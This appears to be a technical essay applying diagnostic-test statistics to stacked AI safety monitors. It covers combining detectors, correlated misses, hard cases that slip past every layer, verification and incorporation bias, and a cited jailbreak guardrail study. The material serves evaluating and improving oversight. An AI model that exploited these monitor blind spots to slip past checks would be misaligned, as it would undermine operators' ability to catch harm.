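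The share of traffic that A passes on to B is the escalation rate, which depends only on A and the prevalence:

$$\pi \cdot Se_A + (1 - \pi)(1 - Sp_A) = 0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.9999 \times 0.10 \approx 10.0\%$$

If A costs one unit per exchange and B costs ten, running both on every exchange costs 11 million units. Running A first and B on A's flags costs 2.0 million, while running B first and A on B's flags costs 10.01 million. Both orders produce the same errors, so the cheaper detector should go first.

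OR saves much less here. The second detector can skip only the exchanges that the first has already flagged, so it still has to check about 90% of the traffic. The total with A first is 10.0 million units. Böttcher and colleagues compare the number of tests each rule needs and find that AND saves more unless the condition is common. With typical error rates, the two rules save the same number of tests when prevalence is about 50%.

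*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar calculation for COVID-19. It simulates a rapid test with 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity, followed by a laboratory test with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity for those who test positive. Among 100,000 people, the laboratory would have to run only 3,034 tests if 0.05% were infected, and 16,400 if 20% were. But the combined sensitivity is 63%, so at 20% the two-step procedure would miss 7,400 of the 20,000 infected people.

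Because of timing, the two ways of running the detectors can prevent different amounts of harm even when they flag the same exchanges. In a series pipeline, an escalated exchange waits for the second verdict, and if the service streams the reply in the meantime, the user may already have read the harmful part. Running in series also leaves the operator with less data, since the logs contain no verdict from B on anything that A cleared, and estimating error rates from such incomplete records takes special methods.

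The terms "serial" and "parallel" can mislead, because some authors use them for the AND and OR rules themselves. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* (Mathevon, Foucras and colleagues, 2017), a study of tests for a bowel disease in sheep, uses "serial testing" to mean AND and "parallel testing" to mean OR, although every animal had every test.

### How far the independence figures can be wrong

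To drop the independence assumption, add a covariance term for each true status. Let c₊ be the share of harmful exchanges that both detectors flag, minus the share that independence predicts. Let c₋ be the same difference for harmless exchanges. The formulas that Mathevon and colleagues used then become, in the present notation:

$$Se_{AND} = Se_A Se_B + c_+ \qquad Sp_{AND} = 1 - (1 - Sp_A)(1 - Sp_B) - c_-$$

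$$Se_{OR} = 1 - (1 - Se_A)(1 - Se_B) - c_+ \qquad Sp_{OR} = Sp_A Sp_B + c_-$$

Positive dependence can therefore help or hurt. When detectors tend to agree on harmful exchanges, sensitivity rises under AND and falls under OR. When they tend to agree on harmless exchanges, false flags increase under AND and decrease under OR. The ideal pair for an AND pipeline would catch the same harmful exchanges but falsely flag different harmless ones.

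The component figures put limits on the covariances. Detector A misses five of the 100 harmful exchanges and B misses ten. If A's five are all among B's ten, five get past both detectors. If the misses don't overlap at all, none do. Likewise, B's 9,999 false flags could all be among A's 99,990, or none of them could. In general,

$$\max(0,\; Se_A + Se_B - 1) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{both flag} \mid \text{harmful}) \;\le\; \min(Se_A, Se_B)$$

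and the same inequality holds for harmless exchanges, with false positive rates in place of sensitivities. These are the Boole–Fréchet bounds. Böttcher and colleagues note that no tighter bounds exist for someone who knows only the individual error rates. For A and B they give:

| | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: sensitivity | 85.5% | 85% | 90% |
| AND: false positive rate | 0.1% | 0% | 1% |
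| AND: PPV | 7.9% | 0.84% | 100% |
| OR: share of harm missed | 0.5% | 0% | 5% |
| OR: false positive rate | 10.9% | 10% | 11% |

The individual detectors' error rates give fairly reliable estimates of AND's sensitivity and OR's false positive rate. They are less reliable for estimating AND's false positives and OR's misses, which people usually add a second detector to reduce. Under independence, each of these is the product of two small numbers, but the true figure could be ten times as large. At the bottom of its range, AND's PPV is slightly lower than B's alone, so adding A would only cause a few extra misses. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, also warn that AND usually raises PPV but isn't guaranteed to.

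The extremes are unlikely, but even a small correlation can make the calculation badly wrong. The correlation coefficient is the covariance divided by the product of the two verdicts' standard deviations. For A and B on harmless exchanges, it can be at most 0.30, because A flags ten times as many of them as B does. At that value, A flags every harmless exchange that B flags. A correlation of 0.1, which an engineer would probably think negligible, raises the number of harmless exchanges that both flag from 1,000 to nearly 4,000. If nothing else changes, this cuts the PPV of AND from 7.9% to 2.1%.

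Adding detectors widens the gap between the miss rate expected under independence and the worst-case bound. When four detectors each miss 10% of harmful exchanges, combining them with OR misses one in 10,000 if their misses are independent, but as many as one in ten if they all miss the same exchanges.

### Easy and hard cases

Detectors become dependent when some cases are harder than others for all of them. Take two detectors and suppose that 90% of harmful exchanges are easy, so that each detector catches 99% of them, and 10% are hard, so that each catches 20%. Overall, each has a sensitivity of 91.1% and misses 8.9%. Suppose also that the detectors really are independent within each group. Under OR, the share they both miss is

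$$0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.8^2 = 6.4\%$$

Adding the second detector cuts the miss rate only from 8.9% to 6.4%, and almost every missed exchange is a hard one. Multiplying the two detectors' overall miss rates would give 0.089², or 0.8%, which is an eighth of the actual rate. A third detector of the same type would cut the rate to 5.1%, and even with ten, 1.1% of harmful exchanges would get through.

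The dependence in this example arises because the overall figures average over two groups of cases that differ in difficulty, not because either detector influences the other. c₊ is the covariance of the two detectors' sensitivities across the groups, here 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.99 − 0.20)², or about 0.056. It is zero if either detector does equally well on easy and hard cases, and negative if one does better on the easy cases and the other does better on the hard ones.

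Adding a less sensitive detector can therefore reduce misses more than adding a more sensitive one, so a buyer who ranks detectors by sensitivity alone can choose the wrong product. Suppose the service could add a detector that catches only 70% of harmful exchanges, including 70% of the hard ones. Together with one of the original detectors, it would miss 0.3 × 8.9%, or 2.7%, less than half of the 6.4% missed by the pair with higher individual scores.

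Harmless exchanges vary in difficulty as well. Suppose that 2% of the harmless exchanges in the running example are about biology, and that A flags 80% of these and B flags 40%. Their other false flags are spread at random over the remaining harmless exchanges, and their overall false positive rates are still 10% and 1%. About 6,600 harmless exchanges now get flags from both detectors, instead of 1,000, and most of them are about biology. If the AND pipeline still catches 85.5% of harmful exchanges, its PPV is 1.3%.

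AI detectors may make mistakes on the same cases for many reasons. Developers may train them on the same examples, build them from the same language model or have the same people label their data. Using different detection methods should help, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* considers it reasonable to assume independent errors only when tests are based on different biology, such as one that looks for a visible lesion and one that detects a pathogen's DNA.

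But detectors that use different methods may still make dependent errors. Mathevon and colleagues tested 1,197 sheep with two blood tests for antibodies and one test for bacterial DNA in faeces. They had no perfect test for comparison, so they fitted statistical models that treated the true infection status as unknown. As expected, the models fitted far better when they allowed the two antibody tests to be dependent. They also fitted better when they allowed dependence between the antibody tests and the DNA test, though the evidence for this was clear only in uninfected animals. Models that left out this dependence gave higher estimates of sensitivity and specificity, so assuming independence made the tests look better than the data supported.

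Attackers who adapt to a service can also cause its layers to miss the same attacks, even if those layers rarely miss the same ordinary cases.

### Measured dependence in medical tests

Fanshawe and colleagues give a measured example using the faecal immunochemical test, which checks for traces of blood in stool. Doctors use it to decide which patients with bowel symptoms need further investigation. They had data on 1,309 patients in the Oxford area who took the test twice. Ten of these patients had colorectal cancer, according to hospital records.

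| First test | Second test | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 8 | 63 |
| Positive | Negative | 1 | 66 |
| Negative | Positive | 0 | 48 |
| Negative | Negative | 1 | 1,122 |

The first test caught nine of the ten cancers and had a specificity of 90.1%. Fanshawe and colleagues first used only these figures to predict how the test and a repeat would perform together under OR. Assuming that the repeat had the same accuracy and independent errors, they predicted a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 81.1%. The observed figures were 90.0% and 86.4%. The repeat added 48 false positives and found no further cancers, because the one cancer patient whom the first test missed tested negative again.

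The table can also be used to check the AND rule. The first test was positive for 129 of the 1,299 patients without cancer, and the second for 111. If these errors were independent, both tests would have been positive for about 11 of these patients, but both were positive for 63. The PPV of two positive results would have been about 40% under independence, but the observed PPV was 11%.

The correlation between the two results was 0.67 among patients with cancer and 0.48 among those without. The figure for cancer patients rests on ten people and is very uncertain. In a model that allowed for cancers missing from the hospital records, the 95% interval for this correlation ran from 0.07 to 0.93. The figure for patients without cancer is much more certain, with an interval from 0.40 to 0.56. The study is therefore good evidence that false positives repeat, but weak evidence on whether misses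 do.

Repeating one test is an extreme case of dependence, since whatever caused the first false positive may well still be present. Different products can also be strongly dependent. Böttcher and colleagues analysed data on the 36 pairs formed by nine COVID-19 antibody tests. Among people who had been infected, both tests in a pair were positive on average 1.42 times as often as independence predicted. If that factor applied to two tests with 60% sensitivity each, flagging a person when either test is positive (the OR rule) would miss 31% of infections, compared with 16% if the tests were independent.

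Among uninfected people, the corresponding factor for two negative results averaged 0.99. I would not rely on this closeness to 1 as evidence of independence, because the tests had specificities between 95% and 100%, so nearly every pair of results was negative. For two tests with 98% specificity, the factor could not exceed 1.02 even if they made all the same false positives. A developer who wants to know whether two detectors share false alarms should compare the false alarms directly, not the much larger number of correct clearances.

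We can't infer from medical tests how dependent AI detectors are on each other. Developers can measure this dependence for their own detectors, as Cunningham and colleagues did for some of Anthropic's classifiers. The simplest way to publish the result is a table like the one above, with a count for each combination of verdicts and true status. Fanshawe and colleagues recommend such tables for medical studies because readers can calculate the dependence from them.

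### The second stage sees different cases

There is a way to calculate the AND rule's error rates exactly, with no assumption about independence:

$$Se_{AND} = Se_A \times Se_{B \mid A\,flags}$$

The last term is B's sensitivity among the harmful exchanges that A has flagged. The pipeline's false positive rate is A's false positive rate times B's false positive rate among the harmless exchanges that A has flagged. For OR, Thompson (2003), in *Assessing the diagnostic accuracy of a sequence of tests*, gives the pipeline's miss rate as the first test's miss rate times the share of those misses that the second test also misses.

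A second detector's accuracy on the exchanges that the first flagged, or on those it cleared, usually differs from its accuracy on all traffic. Pokharel and colleagues explain that when detectors are positively dependent, the second one's sensitivity is higher among cases the first flagged and lower among those it cleared. In the example with easy and hard exchanges, each detector has an overall sensitivity of 91.1%. The second catches 97.3% of the harmful exchanges that the first flagged, because most of them are easy, but only 28% of the harmful exchanges that the first missed.

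The effect on false positives can be much larger. In the faecal-test data, the second test was falsely positive for 8.5% of all patients without cancer, but for 49% of those whose first test was also falsely positive. Its sensitivity rose much less, from 80% among all patients with cancer to 89% among those whose first test was positive. A positive second result therefore had a likelihood ratio of 9.4 across all patients but only 1.8 among those with a positive first result. A doctor who treated the two positive results as independent would count much of the same evidence twice.

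The right test set for a second stage depends on which cases that stage receives. If it checks what the first stage escalates, developers should test it on escalated cases, because a general test set will usually make its sensitivity look too low and its specificity far too high. If it is meant to catch what the first stage misses, they should test it on those misses, where its sensitivity may be very poor.

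These figures also change whenever the first stage changes. Suppose the first detector in the easy-and-hard example is improved so that it catches 80% of hard exchanges instead of 20%. More hard exchanges then reach the second stage, so its sensitivity on the harmful exchanges it receives falls from 97.3% to 92.5%. The sensitivity of the whole AND pipeline rises from 88.6% to 89.8%, but an operator who watched only the second stage would think the system had got worse.

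### Majority votes and graded scores

With three or more detectors, a service can take a majority vote. For three independent detectors, the sensitivity is

$$Se_1 Se_2 + Se_1 Se_3 + Se_2 Se_3 - 2\, Se_1 Se_2 Se_3$$

and the false positive rate follows from the same formula with false positive rates in place of sensitivities. If the service adds a detector C with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the majority of A, B and C catches 98.1% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.64% of harmless ones. That beats B, the most specific of the three, on both counts.

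The improvement from combining detectors depends on their making different mistakes. Suppose 90% of exchanges are easy, and three detectors each catch 99% of the easy exchanges and 20% of the hard ones. If their errors were independent, their majority vote would have a sensitivity of 97.8%. The actual figure is 91.0%, slightly below the 91.1% of one detector alone. The vote corrects occasional misses on easy exchanges, but on hard ones most of the detectors are usually wrong and outvote any that is right.

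Two verdicts can be combined in 16 ways, three in 256 and four in 65,536, and the best rule may not be a familiar one. Böttcher and colleagues searched all 256 rules for three rapid COVID-19 tests, assuming independence. One efficient rule counted a person as positive if the Siemens test was positive, or if the Abbott and Innova tests both were. It raised sensitivity from 68.7% for the Siemens test alone to 84.6%, with a calculated false positive rate of 0.003%. The false positive rate assumes that the Siemens test has no false positives, but its specificity could have been as low as 98%.

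All of these rules reduce each detector's output to yes or no, so they lose the difference between a score just above the threshold and one far above it. The "believe the extreme" rule keeps some of that information. The service acts at once on a very high or very low score from the first detector, and runs the second only on scores in between. Suppose that A gives a very high score to 40% of harmful exchanges and a middling one to 55%, and that the figures for harmless exchanges are 0.01% and 9.99%. If the service blocks the very high scores and lets B decide the middling ones, and the detectors' errors are independent, sensitivity is 89.5% with about 1,100 false flags. The AND rule catches 85.5% with 1,000 false flags. The service therefore catches four more harmful exchanges and raises about 100 more false flags than under AND, and it can block the clearest cases without waiting for B.

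When detectors give scores, operators should also choose the detectors' thresholds together. Thompson illustrates this with a hypothetical test given twice under the OR rule, with the overall false positive rate limited to 10%. Using the same threshold both times gives a sensitivity of 35%. A strict threshold the first time and a looser one the second gives 39%, while a poor pair of thresholds with the same number of false positives gives 30%. Tuning each test separately can't identify the best pair, because the combined result depends on how the two scores vary together.

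### Ranking by the joint likelihood ratio

There is a best way to use all the scores at once. Suppose a and b are the scores that two detectors give an exchange. The joint likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that pair of scores on a harmful exchange, divided by the probability of seeing it on a harmless one:

$$LR(a, b) = \frac{f(a, b \mid \text{harmful})}{f(a, b \mid \text{harmless})}$$

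For continuous scores, f is a probability density. The service ranks exchanges by this ratio and flags from the top down until it reaches the highest false positive rate it can accept. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), no other rule based on the same scores has higher sensitivity at that false positive rate.

The ratio measures how much harm the service catches for each unit added to the false positive rate, so the service should flag the exchanges with the highest ratios first. Any other rule with the same false positive rate must leave out some exchanges from the top of the ranking and include others from lower down. The two groups add equally to the false positive rate, but the group from lower down contains less harm.

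If A and B give yes-or-no verdicts and are independent, the likelihood ratio is 855 for exchanges that both flag, 5.0 for those that only B flags, 0.96 for those that only A flags and 0.006 for those that neither flags. As the allowed false positive rate rises, the best rule changes from AND to B alone, then to OR. A alone is never the best choice, because choosing at random between B alone and OR, with suitable weights, could match A's sensitivity of 95% with a false positive rate of 6.2%, against A's 10%. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* (2026) includes random choice in its formal statement of the lemma. The rule may decide at random when a case falls exactly on the threshold, so that it uses the full allowed false positive rate.

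*Combining several screening tests* (McIntosh and Pepe, 2002) applies the lemma to medical screening. It shows that the risk score, which is the probability of disease given all the test results, has the highest possible ROC curve at every point. The risk score ranks cases in the same order as the likelihood ratio, because the odds of disease given the results are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on prevalence or on how serious each kind of mistake is. These affect only the operator's choice of how far down the ranking to flag.

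To calculate the exact ratio, a developer needs the joint distribution of the detectors' scores, both among harmful exchanges and among harmless ones, and separate ROC curves don't provide it. Even if each detector only gives a yes-or-no verdict, five detectors can produce 32 combinations, so a full description takes 31 probabilities for harmful exchanges and another 31 for harmless ones. If the detectors are independent within each group, five probabilities per group are enough.

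The simplest approach is to assume independence, because the joint likelihood ratio is then the product of the separate ones. This product can be far too high. In the faecal tests, the likelihood ratios of a positive result were 9.1 for the first test and 9.4 for the second, which multiply to 85, but the actual ratio for two positive results was 16. The product can still put cases in roughly the right order. *Merging microarray data from separate breast cancer studies* used such a score to predict outcomes from gene activity, and the method worked well on separate test data even though the paper acknowledged that the independence assumption was "surely violated in practice". A service may therefore be able to assume independence if it only needs a ranking, but it needs the actual ratio if it compares probabilities of harm with costs, as in the threshold rule.

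McIntosh and Pepe's result also supports a more flexible method, estimating the risk score by regression. In logistic regression, the log odds of harm are a constant plus a weighted sum of the detectors' scores, and the developer fits the weights to labelled cases on which every detector has run. This partly accounts for dependence, since two detectors that largely duplicate each other end up sharing the weight. It also works when the developer has deliberately collected a much higher share of harmful cases than ordinary traffic contains. If the model is right, this changes only the constant, which does not affect how cases are ranked.

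If the model is wrong, the optimality guarantee no longer applies. Pepe, Cai and colleagues (2005), in *Combining Predictors for Classification using the Area Under the ROC Curve*, examined protein measurements from 167 men with prostate cancer and 81 without. For most pairs of proteins, logistic regression did about as well as choosing the weights to maximise the area under the ROC curve, but for some pairs its combined score did worse than one of the two proteins alone. Pepe and colleagues preferred to maximise the area directly, but a developer monitoring for rare harm would do better to choose weights that give high sensitivity at the false positive rate the service will use.

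Whichever method the developer chooses, the hardest part of the joint distribution to learn is where every detector gives a low score to a harmful exchange. If A's and B's misses were independent, about half of all samples of 100 labelled harmful exchanges would contain one that both detectors miss. A sample would contain at most five if B also missed everything that A missed. A developer would need many more labelled cases to tell these possibilities apart reliably, and reviewers are least likely to see the harmful exchanges that no detector flags.

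## How labels and samples distort the estimates

The calculations so far have assumed that the harmful exchanges are known. In practice, an operator learns whether an exchange is harmful only if somebody checks it, and the detectors usually determine which exchanges get checked. The checker also makes mistakes. Statisticians use the term "reference standard" for the method of deciding whether a case truly has the target condition. For an AI service, it might be a panel of experts, a single contractor or another language model.

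### Reviewing only the flags

Suppose detectors A and B run in series under the AND rule, with independent errors, and reviewers read every exchange that the pipeline flags. They can estimate PPV well, because they see all the flags. They can't estimate sensitivity, because 14.5 of the 100 harmful exchanges are in groups they never look at:

| | Exchanges | Harmful | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
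| Flagged by both | 1,085 | 85.5 | 1 in 13 |
| Escalated by A, cleared by B | about 99,000 | 9.5 | 1 in 10,400 |
| Never escalated | about 900,000 | 5 | 1 in 180,000 |

This problem is called partial verification. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that leaving out the unchecked cases makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. If reviewers read only flagged cases, they can't find any misses, so the apparent sensitivity is 100%. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which had this bias.

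The obvious remedy, reviewing a random sample of unflagged exchanges as well, requires a very large sample. Reviewers who read 10,000 of them would find 0.145 harmful ones on average, so about 87% of the time they would find none. They would have to read about 69,000 to expect to find one.

Stratified sampling finds more misses with the same number of reviews. The operator divides the unflagged exchanges into groups and reviews a larger share of the groups where harm is more likely. Using all 10,000 reviews on exchanges that A escalated and B cleared would raise the expected number of misses found from 0.145 to 0.96. However, a third of the misses are among the exchanges that A never escalated, so the operator has to review some of those too.

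The operator then has to weight the results. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91%, and its specificity is 58%. But each cancer found after a normal scan stands for ten, because only a tenth of those patients had a biopsy. The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, divides each count by the share of its group that was checked:

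$$Se = \frac{50/0.75}{50/0.75 + 5/0.10} = 57\%$$

The corrected specificity is 91%, so the uncorrected figures made an insensitive but specific scan look like the opposite.

The correction is unbiased but very unstable when reviewers find few misses. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%, and with one it would have been 87%. Cronin and Vickers also looked at a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The researchers had found no false negatives among the women they checked, but a single one would have cut the figure to 70%.

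The same thing would happen in the running example. Suppose reviewers read a tenth of the exchanges that B cleared and a hundredth of those that A never escalated, about 19,000 in all. They would probably find either no misses, which gives an estimated sensitivity of 100%, or one miss among those B cleared, which gives 90%. But if they found one among the exchanges that A never escalated, it would count as 100 misses and lower the estimate to 46%.

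The weights are also valid only if the operator knows how likely each exchange was to be reviewed. If reviewers add exchanges that users complained about or that looked odd, the operator has to record those separately.

Another way to estimate the misses is to run two detectors on all traffic and compare what they catch. Fanshawe and colleagues describe "capture-recapture" estimators, which use the overlap between two tests to infer how many cases both missed. If the detectors' errors are independent, the number missed by both is the number caught only by A, times the number caught only by B, divided by the number caught by both. In the running example this is 9.5 × 4.5 / 85.5, or 0.5, which is correct. But if some cases are hard for both detectors, the estimate can be badly wrong. In the earlier easy-and-hard example, with 1,000 harmful exchanges, the formula gives fewer than one missed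 by both, when the actual number is 64.

So operators still need seeded test cases, which are known harmful exchanges that a tester feeds into the pipeline. A tester can write 300 of them, but finding 300 in live traffic would mean reading about three million exchanges. Seeded tests measure sensitivity directly, but they can't measure PPV because the tester chooses the share of harmful cases. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, make the same point about medical studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately. They also cite an analysis of 184 studies in which this design overestimated diagnostic performance threefold, because the patients tend to be very sick and the controls very healthy.

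### Errors in the reference standard

When harm is rare, a few wrong labels on harmless exchanges can outnumber all the correct labels on harmful ones. Suppose a labeller reads the whole million, recognises every harmful exchange, and wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless ones as harmful. The labeller has then marked 1,100 exchanges as harmful, of which 1,000 are harmless. If the labeller's errors are unrelated to detector B's, B flags 90 of the truly harmful exchanges and 10 of the mislabelled ones, so its measured sensitivity is 9% although its true sensitivity is 90%. If B instead flags every exchange that the labeller gets wrong, its measured sensitivity is 99%.

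On a test set that is half harmful, the same labeller's errors would barely distort the estimate, and B's measured sensitivity would be 89.9%. A labeller good enough for a benchmark may therefore be useless for measuring sensitivity on live traffic.

Shared errors are likely when the labeller and the detector read the same text. A disguise that fools the detector may also fool the labeller, and the miss is then counted as a true negative. The best evidence comes from dentistry. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the reference standard was a human reading of the same image the system had seen. But a single digital X-ray shows only about 27% of the disease that tissue examination reveals.

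Alkhattab and Bokhary worked out what this could mean for a system that flags 90% of the cases the human reader flags and 2% of the rest. If the system responds to the disease only through what the reader can see, its sensitivity for the disease itself is

$$0.90 \times 0.27 + 0.02 \times 0.73 \approx 26\%$$

They call this a scenario rather than a correction, because a system might notice some of what readers miss. They also compare two evaluations of one commercial product, which had a sensitivity of 92.3% against people who read the same X-rays and 47.9% against experts who read three-dimensional scans. The labels may explain only part of the gap, because the first evaluation used 20 X-rays and the patients and conditions also differed.

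To solve this problem, the reference standard has to use information that the detector lacked, such as the rest of the account's history or a specialist's judgement of whether the instructions would work. Hiding the detector's verdict from labellers doesn't solve it.

Labellers also disagree with each other. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Two annotators independently looked for defects in 80 test conversations. One marked 15 conversations as defective and the other marked nine, with eight in common. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, but mostly because both left 64 unmarked. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was 0.61, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.83. Treating the first annotator's labels as the truth gives the second a sensitivity of 53%, while treating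 the second's as the truth gives the first a sensitivity of 89%. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect, so a single annotator's labels would have understated the number of defects.

*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* uses kappa to correct accuracy figures when both the test and the reference depend on experts' unreliable readings. It finds that sensitivity and specificity are underestimated without the correction. But kappa can't reveal a blind spot that all the labellers share, because they may agree perfectly on a case they all get wrong. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, argued from simulations of expert panels that forcing labellers to answer yes or no can also do harm. Recording how sure the labellers were would preserve information that is lost in a yes-or-no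 answer.

Many developers now use a language model as the grader because it is cheap. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw share of cases a grader marks as positive is too high when the true share is low, and too low when the true share is high. For a grader with detector B's error rates, the raw share is too high whenever the true share is below 9%, and the true share of harmful exchanges is far lower than that. If 0.01% of exchanges are harmful, this grader would mark 1.01% as harmful, about a hundred times the true share.

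An operator might save money by having experts read the flags while a language model grades everything else. Pavlou and colleagues warn that using a better reference standard for positive results than for negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity. The experts should at least read a sample of what the model graded as well.

An operator with no trustworthy labels can treat the truth as unknown and fit a latent-class model, as Mathevon and colleagues did for the sheep tests. These models generally need at least three results on each case, according to Fanshawe and colleagues. They also need assumptions about how the errors depend on each other, which is often what the operator wants to find out.

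### When the monitor helps decide the truth

Incorporation bias arises when the result of the test under study forms part of the reference standard. In the extreme case, it is the whole reference standard. For example, if a filter blocks every response it classifies as harmful and the tester then uses the same filter, at the same threshold, to check the remaining responses, the tester will find no harmful ones, however many got through.

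Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, used the same classifier to filter a model's responses and to judge whether the final responses were harmful. He searched for the combination of safety instructions and filter that worked best with a small open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. The filter replaced a response with a stock refusal if the classifier's score reached a threshold. Abdulkadir acknowledges that the filter and the metrics would share any blind spot.

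With no safety instructions, the measured success rate of jailbreak prompts was 98% without the filter and 90% with it. The 90% is strangely high, because at the setting Abdulkadir calls "mild", the filter replaced every response that scored 0.5 or more with a stock refusal. Any original response that remained had a score below 0.5. Abdulkadir doesn't state the threshold he used for grading. If it was also 0.5, all of the "successes" must have been stock refusals that the classifier marked as harmful, perhaps because it scores the prompt along with the response. If it was lower, some could have been harmful answers that the filter let through. Either way, the 90% isn't a usable estimate of how often harmful answers reached the user.

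The bias can therefore run in either direction. A shared blind spot hides misses, while a grader that reacts to the prompt can count successful blocks as failures. Reading the 45 responses behind the 90% figure would have shown which error occurred here.

Weaker forms are probably more common. A reviewer who sees the classifier's verdict before reading an exchange may look harder for harm if the exchange was flagged. Pavlou and colleagues call this diagnostic review bias. The simplest precaution is to mix flagged and unflagged exchanges and hide the verdicts. A grader trained on the monitor's outputs would also tend to repeat the monitor's mistakes, even though it is nominally a separate model.

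### Blatant and subtle cases

Sensitivity depends on the mix of easy and hard cases, so a test result may not hold for live traffic even if every label is correct. Suppose a monitor catches 98% of blatant harmful requests and 40% of subtle ones. If 90% of the harmful requests in the test set are blatant, its sensitivity is 92%. If only half are blatant in live traffic, its sensitivity there is 69%.

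Medical researchers call this spectrum bias, and it can be large. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite an AI system that found 34% of dental lesions smaller than a millimetre and at least 80% of those between one and five millimetres. Pavlou and colleagues compare studies of ultrasound scans for blood clots in the leg. A study that enrolled every eligible patient in turn reported a sensitivity of 70%, while others that did not enrol patients this way reported 100%, possibly because they left out difficult cases.

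In conversations, "subtle" often means that the evidence is spread over several messages. In the coffee-ordering study, the automated judge caught some defects visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic. It caught almost none that required comparing messages, such as a customer's "confirm" that referred to an offer three turns earlier. The test conversations contained more of these multi-message defects than ordinary traffic would, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made the judge look worse than it would in normal use. An unrepresentative test set can therefore understate performance as well as overstate it.

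An operator can adjust for the mix by measuring sensitivity separately for each kind of case and weighting by each kind's share of live traffic. Those shares are hard to find out because the cases the monitor catches are disproportionately easy. With 50 blatant and 50 subtle harmful requests, the monitor above catches 49 and 20, so 71% of the harmful requests the operator sees are blatant. Using the shares among caught requests as weights gives a sensitivity of 81%, which is still higher than the true 69%. Dividing each count by the sensitivity for that kind recovers the true numbers (49 / 0.98 = 50 and 20 / 0.40 = 50). This works only for kinds of attack that the tester included, because a new jailbreak has no measured sensitivity to divide by.

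### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

An operator who can't label enough traffic may try to work backwards from the flag rate in the logs, which equals the denominator of Bayes' rule:

$$\text{flag rate} = \pi \cdot Se + (1 - \pi)(1 - Sp)$$

Solving for the prevalence π gives

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{\text{flag rate} + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimate, named after a 1978 paper on screening tests. Researchers have recently applied it to language-model graders, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way.

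The formula is exact if the error rates are exact, but for rare harm it is extremely fragile. The AND pipeline in the running example has a sensitivity of 85.5%, a specificity of 99.9% and a flag rate of 0.10854%. Small changes in the assumed specificity have a large effect on the estimate:

| Assumed specificity | Estimated harmful exchanges per million |
|---|---|
| 99.91% | 217 |
| 99.90% | 100 |
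| 99.89% | −17 |

The estimate in the last row is negative because a specificity of 99.89% implies more false flags than there were flags in total. An error in sensitivity changes the estimate much less. Assuming a sensitivity of 70% instead of 85.5% would give 122 harmful exchanges.

An operator using this method would need to measure specificity on roughly half a million harmless exchanges to show with 95% confidence that any of the flags are correct. It would be far easier for reviewers to read the 1,085 flagged exchanges. They would find about 85.5 harmful ones, and dividing that by the 85.5% sensitivity from seeded tests gives an estimate of 100 harmful exchanges in total, without using specificity. This estimate still depends on the seeded cases resembling real ones.

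Lee and colleagues give a variance formula that shows where the uncertainty comes from. In the present notation, with n exchanges in the traffic sample, m₀ labelled harmless cases and m₁ labelled harmful ones, and r for the flag rate, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\pi}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \pi^2\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}$$

When π is tiny, the last term in the numerator almost vanishes, and the uncertainty about specificity remains. The most efficient way to use a labelling budget for this purpose would be to label about 900 harmless cases for each harmful one. An operator who wants to measure sensitivity needs mostly harmful cases instead.

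The denominator contains Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) recommends checking J before trusting a corrected estimate, because the correction becomes unstable as J approaches zero. This check isn't enough when harm is rare. The pipeline above has a high J of 0.854, but its estimate still turns negative after a change of 0.01 percentage points in specificity.

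Fiedler also warns about reusing error rates across models. He compared the accuracy of two language models on biology questions, using a grader that judged one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. When he applied one set of error rates to both, the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. An operator who compares harm before and after a model update could make the same mistake. If the new model's writing style raised the false positive rate in the running example from 0.100% to 0.111%, and the operator kept using the old rate, the estimate would rise from 100 harmful exchanges to about 230 with no change in actual harm.

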